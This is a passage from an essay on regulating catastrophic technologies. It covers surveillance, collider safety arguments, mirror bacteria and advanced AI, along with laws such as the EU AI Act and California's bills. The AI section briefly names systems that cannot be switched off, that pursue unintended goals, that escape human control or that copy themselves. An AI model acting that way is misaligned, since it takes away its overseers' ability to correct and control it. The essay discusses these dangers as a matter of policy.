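The calculation also leaves out the harm surveillance would do to people even if it didn't lead to tyranny. For someone with 40 years left to live, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of death is worth at most about five months of life. If constant surveillance made each of those 40 years 1 per cent worse, that loss alone would cancel the benefit.

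Small errors in the estimates could reverse the result too. If the regime's own weapons created a 0.4 per cent chance of extinction, the net reduction would be only 0.6 percentage points, and tyranny would have to be less than 40 per cent as bad as extinction. If safeguards cut the added chance of tyranny from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent, the original regime would pass even if tyranny were nearly twice as bad as extinction. Nobody can measure these probabilities so precisely, but the figures show how much the result depends on the safeguards.

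### Rights, needs and procedures

The argument from rights lets the state stop developers who endanger others, but most people under surveillance endanger nobody, and the state would be exposing them to a risk of tyranny without their consent. Hansson would allow this only as part of a fair system that works to each person's advantage. Suppose the tyranny would kill members of a persecuted minority. Surveillance would lower their risk of dying in an extinction by one percentage point but add a 1.5-point risk of dying through persecution, so their chance of being killed would rise by about half a point. Surveillance would then fail Hansson's condition, even if it benefited everyone else.

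If survival has strict priority over all other needs, the regime looks justified, because most people would survive a tyranny. However, the duty Brownsword ranks highest also covers trust and independent moral judgement. Constant surveillance threatens both, so his ranking doesn't settle whether the regime is justified. A theorist who weighed vital needs against each other might accept the regime, but only if the danger of extinction was well supported and nothing less intrusive would work.

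On a purely procedural account, whether the regime is justified depends on who authorised it. Bostrom notes that his hypothesis is consistent with one superpower imposing order on everyone else. A proceduralist would reject this however many lives it saved. She could consider a worldwide vote instead. But her best argument against risking extinction was that no majority may destroy the conditions that make voting fair, and a lasting tyranny would also destroy them. The chance of losing those conditions is 2 per cent without the regime and 2.5 per cent with it, so on this ground alone she should vote against it. But that treats dictatorship as no better than everyone's death, which is hard to believe.

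### Proportionate means and where they fail

Courts in many countries test whether government restrictions on people's rights are proportionate. A restriction must have a legitimate aim, help achieve it, be no more intrusive than necessary, and not do more harm than good. Preventing extinction is a legitimate aim, but a restriction meant to prevent it could still fail any of the other requirements.

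The requirement of necessity favours controlling scarce materials before monitoring people. Inspectors can keep track of enriched uranium without watching people's private lives. Bostrom suggests a similar approach to biology, in which a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that synthesis machines need not be sold to anyone who wants one. Some laboratories would also have to screen their staff. These measures would intrude mainly on specialists and their customers, a much smaller group than the eight billion people the panopticon would monitor.

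If a government needs to watch particular people, an independent court should review each case, and the power should expire unless the legislature renews it. Limits on deadly technologies should continue by default, but powers over people should usually expire by default, because officials can use such powers to stay in office.

Dividing authority also makes abuse harder. Bostrom describes surveillance that would operate only with the permission of several independent bodies, each seeing no more than it needed. If three such bodies each had a 10 per cent chance of falling under a tyrant's control, the chance that all three did would be 0.1 per cent. But if one party appointed all three, a tyrant might gain control of them all through a single election. Divided authority can also block necessary action. If each body had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a genuine emergency request,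 at least one would refuse about 27 per cent of the time.

These limits work poorly for a technology that needs no scarce input. Nielsen (2023) calls simple and easily executed methods of mass destruction "recipes for ruin". Bostrom's bomb is made of glass, metal and a battery, so officials would have no special material to control. Open review would be difficult because explaining why the government needed its powers might reveal the recipe. Setting an expiry date on those powers would be dangerous because the recipe would still work after they lapsed.

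Officials could try to prevent the discovery instead. Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can identify the dangerous ones and avoid them. This would intrude on far fewer people than universal surveillance, and it deserves to be tried first. But a detailed map could also help someone looking for a weapon, and it couldn't protect people from a discovery its makers had missed.

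Bostrom warns that once somebody publishes such a recipe, governments might have only hours or days to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a tentative critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects worldwide surveillance as things stand, partly because it could lead to permanent totalitarianism. Proportionality also counts against it while the recipe is only a possibility. If scientists found good evidence that one existed, proportionality might permit very intrusive powers, but by then there might be no time to establish them.

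## What the arguments support in three cases: particle colliders, mirror life and advanced AI

A government can stop a particle collider without monitoring people's private lives, because the machine is several kilometres long, publicly funded and runs only if its operators decide to switch it on. Mirror bacteria and advanced AI are harder to control. The three cases also differ in how strong the evidence of danger is and in what people would lose if the technology were restricted, so the same moral arguments support different limits in each.

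### The Brookhaven collider

In 2000, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State began smashing gold nuclei together to recreate the kind of matter that filled the universe just after the Big Bang. Some people had feared that a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or shift empty space into a more stable state, destroying everything. Most of the worry concerned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain particles called strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet might attract and absorb one atomic nucleus after another until the Earth was a dense ball about 200 metres across.

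Public alarm grew after the physicist Frank Wilczek discussed strangelets, small lumps of strange matter, in Scientific American in 1999, although he thought a disaster "not plausible", according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Wilczek, Jaffe, Busza and a fourth physicist then reviewed the danger in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They listed four conditions for a strangelet disaster: strange matter must be stable in bulk, strangelets must last long enough to do harm, the collider must be able to make them, and they must be negatively charged. The physicists thought each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect the last two. They concluded that well-established physics excluded all the disaster scenarios they reviewed, so they saw "no reason to delay" the collider.

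They also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth, and none has changed the state of empty space. The collider would add only about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, so the chance of it causing such a change was at most about 2 in 10³⁶.

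Strangelets were harder to rule out this way. The Moon has survived cosmic rays, but a strangelet made there by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it would probably break up, whereas one made in a head-on collision at Brookhaven might come to rest. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. If those collisions produced slow strangelets, the strangelets would end up inside new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. From this, the paper calculated a maximum risk of about one in 500 million a year and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

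That conclusion was wrong even if the limit was right. A machine that carried a one-in-500-million risk every year would have about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out the mistake and converted the published limits into expected deaths, using a world population of six billion:

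| Evidence for the limit | Highest chance of catastrophe in ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Rate of exploding stars | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, more cautious assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

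These figures are limits rather than estimates, and Kent accepted that the real risk was zero if current theory was correct. But he argued that anyone who relies on a limit alone must be willing to proceed even if the risk is that high. He thought no government would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The first version of the Brookhaven review had described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, the reviewers removed the remark and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) also described strangelets to which the limits might not apply, such as ones that decay before reaching a star but last long enough to do damage in a laboratory.

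Kent derived an acceptable level of risk from British rules on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Extinction would kill everyone on Earth, so keeping expected deaths equally low requires a yearly extinction risk of no more than about one in 10¹⁵. The upper limit on the risk inferred from exploding stars was two million times higher. If future people count as much as the living, Kent thought the acceptable risk would fall to about one in 10²².

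Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, preferred to compare the collider's risk with that of an asteroid strike. They suggested that an artificial risk would be acceptable if it were smaller than the risk of human extinction from a large asteroid, which might be roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that the many more deaths from natural causes would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling bystanders a year. His reply is sound because the existence of natural risks does not justify adding avoidable ones.

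Brookhaven went ahead with its collider because its reviewers thought the danger too implausible to count, much as Shue's anti-paranoia requirement would allow. If they were right, none of the moral arguments rules out the collider. The arguments lead to different conclusions only if some doubt remains. If the risk were at its upper limit of one in 50 million, a person with 40 years left to live would lose about 25 seconds in expectation, so a contractualist who judges each person's complaint beforehand could justify the collider by a very small benefit to everyone. Kent added up the deaths and concluded the opposite. An argument from needs also favours caution, since the collider would add to scientific knowledge but not meet anyone's vital needs.

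Waiting would have done little harm, because no one's life depended on the experiment. Kent thought that more theoretical work and cautious initial tests could have reduced the limits considerably. He also wanted the acceptable risk to be agreed in advance, with the involvement of experts who had no stake in the experiment. Even someone who trusts the physicists on strangelets has reason to accept this, because physics cannot determine how much risk people in other countries should have to bear.

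### Safety arguments that may be wrong

A safety report can calculate the chance of a disaster only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out what this leaves out. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The rest of the formula covers the possibility that it isn't. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if so, the total is:

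(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The real chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the best ones. Careful experts also make serious mistakes, even when much is at stake. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because the designers' model left out an important reaction. The strangelet argument from exploding stars has around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far more than one in 500 million.

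Physicists assessing the Brookhaven collider mistakenly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Observers on any planet will find that their own planet has survived, even if most others were destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this flaw in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their calculation put the risk below one in a trillion a year, which is lower than the earlier limit from exploding stars. The episode is good evidence that experts can miss a flaw in a safety argument, but it isn't evidence that the collider was dangerous.

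CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008, prompted fears that it would create black holes that could consume the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists published no probability of such a disaster, though one of them mentioned a figure below one in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, and the published safety case was more persuasive because it had three layers, all of which would have to fail before anyone was in danger. First, black holes should evaporate immediately. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they somehow lost their charge as well, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

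Ord and colleagues still thought this inadequate. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and there was a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety case was flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no argument for a figure that low. This is the weakest part of their reasoning, because a flaw in the safety case doesn't by itself make a disaster likely, and a physicist may have other reasons to think one almost impossible. Their recommendation that one team try to demonstrate a danger while another assesses it impartially is better supported, and following it would cost very little compared with a collider.

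### Mirror life

Collider physicists vouched for the safety of a machine that many of their colleagues wanted to use, whereas some of the biologists who warned about mirror life had hoped to create it. Life's molecules can have left- and right-handed versions, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same ones. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite versions. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in Science, that nobody should make one. Two of the 38 authors later wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. Their change of mind makes self-interest an unlikely explanation for the warning, though it doesn't prove that they are right.

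Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium. Ordinary bacteria often get into the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system usually clears them. A mirror bacterium might instead multiply unchecked. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might also fail to attack it, so it could spread through the environment and infect crops and animals as well as people. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They did not predict human extinction, though a collapse of agriculture and repeated epidemics might cause it.

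The evidence on mirror life is indirect because no mirror organism exists. Experiments show that mirror proteins don't reliably trigger antibodies. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* supports restraint but accepts that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. According to kz24.news' Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers have noted that the bacterium's reversed molecules might also hinder some ways of infecting cells. Either disadvantage might make the organism harmless, but a regulator couldn't safely test this by releasing one.

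The likely benefits of mirror life are modest. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* says that enthusiasts once hoped for a separate industrial biology that could not be infected and would not affect other life. Mirror molecules may also make longer-lasting medicines, but chemists can produce the molecules without a living mirror cell. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* notes that discussion so far has focused on the dangers, so people may still find new uses.

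Adamala and her colleagues recommended that governments ban research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, that funders not support it, and that governments consider controls on a few enabling technologies. They would not restrict other work on mirror molecules or most research on synthetic cells. The ban would stay in place unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous, and officials would review the measures regularly as science advanced.

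Several official bodies have since taken up the warning. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports that Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for international guardrails well before anyone could create a mirror organism. In July 2026, RAND proposed an American strategy to prevent anyone in the world from making one. RAND's *Mirror Life* explains that the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing harms as they appear would not work for mirror life. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* adds that the strategy favours openness and cooperation with China, because a pact among American allies alone might start the race it was meant to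 prevent.

None of these recommendations is binding on laboratories. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect, even though experts largely agree that nobody should create it. There is probably still time to make binding rules. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, says that mirror life does not yet exist and that scientists might be able to develop it in the next 10 to 30 years.

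Adamala and her colleagues argued that mirror bacteria pose a plausible, irreversible and possibly enormous danger, while their benefits are small and mostly available by other means. This reasoning fits almost every argument for regulation. The people at risk have not consented, the bacteria would meet no vital need that something safer couldn't meet, and on Brownsword's ranking they would threaten the conditions on which everyone depends. Even someone who doubts the biology should hesitate. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the biologists are right, a one-in-ten chance that a mirror bacterium would escape once somebody made it, and a one-in-100 chance that its escape would then kill everyone. The result is still 800,000 expected deaths, and a defender of laissez-faire has little to say in reply because chemists can largely provide the benefits without the bacteria.

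The arguments differ mainly over how long a ban should last. Notes from a British government meeting in January 2025 include the remark "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". If that is right, researchers may never get the evidence needed to lift the ban, and waiting will have limited option value. They can still study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which might settle part of the question. If it doesn't, the ban will have to be justified by the size of the danger and may become permanent.

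### The comparison with Asilomar

Critics of the warning can point out that biologists have raised a false alarm before. Biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and met at Asilomar the following year to discuss the risks. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules and banned several types of experiment. Further research suggested that the danger was much smaller than scientists had feared, and by the early 1980s the agency had relaxed most of the rules. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. A permanent ban on recombinant DNA in 1975 would have prevented the development of this insulin and many later medicines.

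The Asilomar rules could be relaxed because researchers were able to test their fears in small steps. They used weakened bacteria and could check whether these survived outside the laboratory, and an escape would probably have done limited harm. Adamala and her colleagues doubt that similar safeguards would be enough for mirror bacteria, because the safeguards might fail through evolution or human error, and someone else could make mirror bacteria without them. *Microbial Primer* likewise concludes that neither secure laboratories nor countermeasures could reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Asilomar therefore supports agreeing on limits early and reviewing them, but it is a poor precedent for allowing work on mirror bacteria to resume in a sealed laboratory.

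It also left out most of the people at risk, since scientists dominated the meeting. In 1976, by contrast, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and appointed a board of local residents to consider it. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with safeguards somewhat stricter than the federal ones. A proceduralist can cite this as evidence that ordinary citizens can judge a technical danger sensibly. But the board had no authority to speak for people outside Cambridge, who would also have suffered if a dangerous organism had escaped.

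### Advanced AI

AI has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence for the collider's safety, which was available in advance, and no single product, like a mirror bacterium, that a law could forbid. The two main dangers Druzin and colleagues describe are that people might be unable to switch off a system much more capable than themselves, and that the system might pursue goals its makers did not intend. Its makers hope for new medicines, scientific discoveries and great wealth, so restraint could mean giving up far more than it would for a collider or a mirror bacterium.

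*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that expert opinion about the probability of disaster should be taken seriously, comparing it with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and decisions about risk often have to depend on rough judgements. The paper also rejects the objection that worrying about AI means being swayed by tiny probabilities, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

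The possibility of a flawed argument raised the tiny estimate of danger from the collider, but it may lower a large estimate of danger from AI, as with the alarming pathogen model discussed earlier. Even if a government halves an expert's estimate of 10 per cent for this reason, the expected death toll is still 400 million, which is a strong reason to act.

Druzin and his co-authors argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI. They say the precautionary principle, which began in environmental law, has become a general principle of international law and now covers any threat to humanity's existence. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires a state to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. On this argument, a state can't cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to let companies endanger everyone.

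This is the argument from rights in legal form, and it has similar difficulties. Druzin and his co-authors accept that lawyers still dispute exactly what the precautionary principle says. A government could reply that it accepted the principle for pollution but not for software, and that human rights treaties mainly oblige it to protect people within its own jurisdiction. If AI would cure diseases, the right to life is also a reason to develop it. And a duty to regulate doesn't determine how strict the rules must be, so a state might claim that a reporting requirement is enough. Others oppose strict rules altogether. McGinnis doubts that regulators can identify the dangerous research, and many governments fear that a rival would overtake them.

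Governments have justified the laws they have adopted on more modest grounds. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is meant to create a single market for trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin and his co-authors object that neither the Act nor the convention directly confronts extinction. This is true of the Act's binding articles, but its preamble mentions problems of human control and models that copy themselves.

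California came closer to a rule against catastrophe with SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a powerful model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. An official analysis described the models covered by the bill as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He therefore disagreed with the bill's supporters more about which rule to adopt than about whether to take precautions.

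A narrower California law followed in 2025. The legislature's stated reasons include the fear that advanced AI could contribute to biological attacks or escape human control, and the hope that it will benefit medicine and the economy. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York has passed a similar law.

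Companies and researchers have also tried to limit AI without legislation. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, but no pause followed. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 are not legally binding, so they don't count as regulation. Voluntary promises may still be useful if they let competitors slow down together. But they give the public little protection when the danger is greatest, because a company can withdraw its promise if a rival pulls ahead.

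The European and Californian laws mostly reflect the harm principle and ordinary protection of living people. People who count future generations will find these laws far too weak, as will many who don't. At a 5 per cent chance of extinction, a person with 40 years left would lose an expected two years of life, and disclosing that risk would not make it permissible to impose it. Under the argument from rights, a developer whose system carried such a risk would need at least a licence that could be refused. Bostrom's calculation for people now alive could favour launching the same system if it would extend their lives enough and further delay would do little to make it safer. A proceduralist would object that the developer had consulted almost none of those people.

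These disagreements matter less if a particular system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, so a regulator first needs a credible estimate of the risk and a limit to compare it with. California's 2025 law may help with the estimate because it requires developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks. But it sets no maximum risk, so each company decides how much is acceptable, much as Brookhaven left that decision to its physicists.
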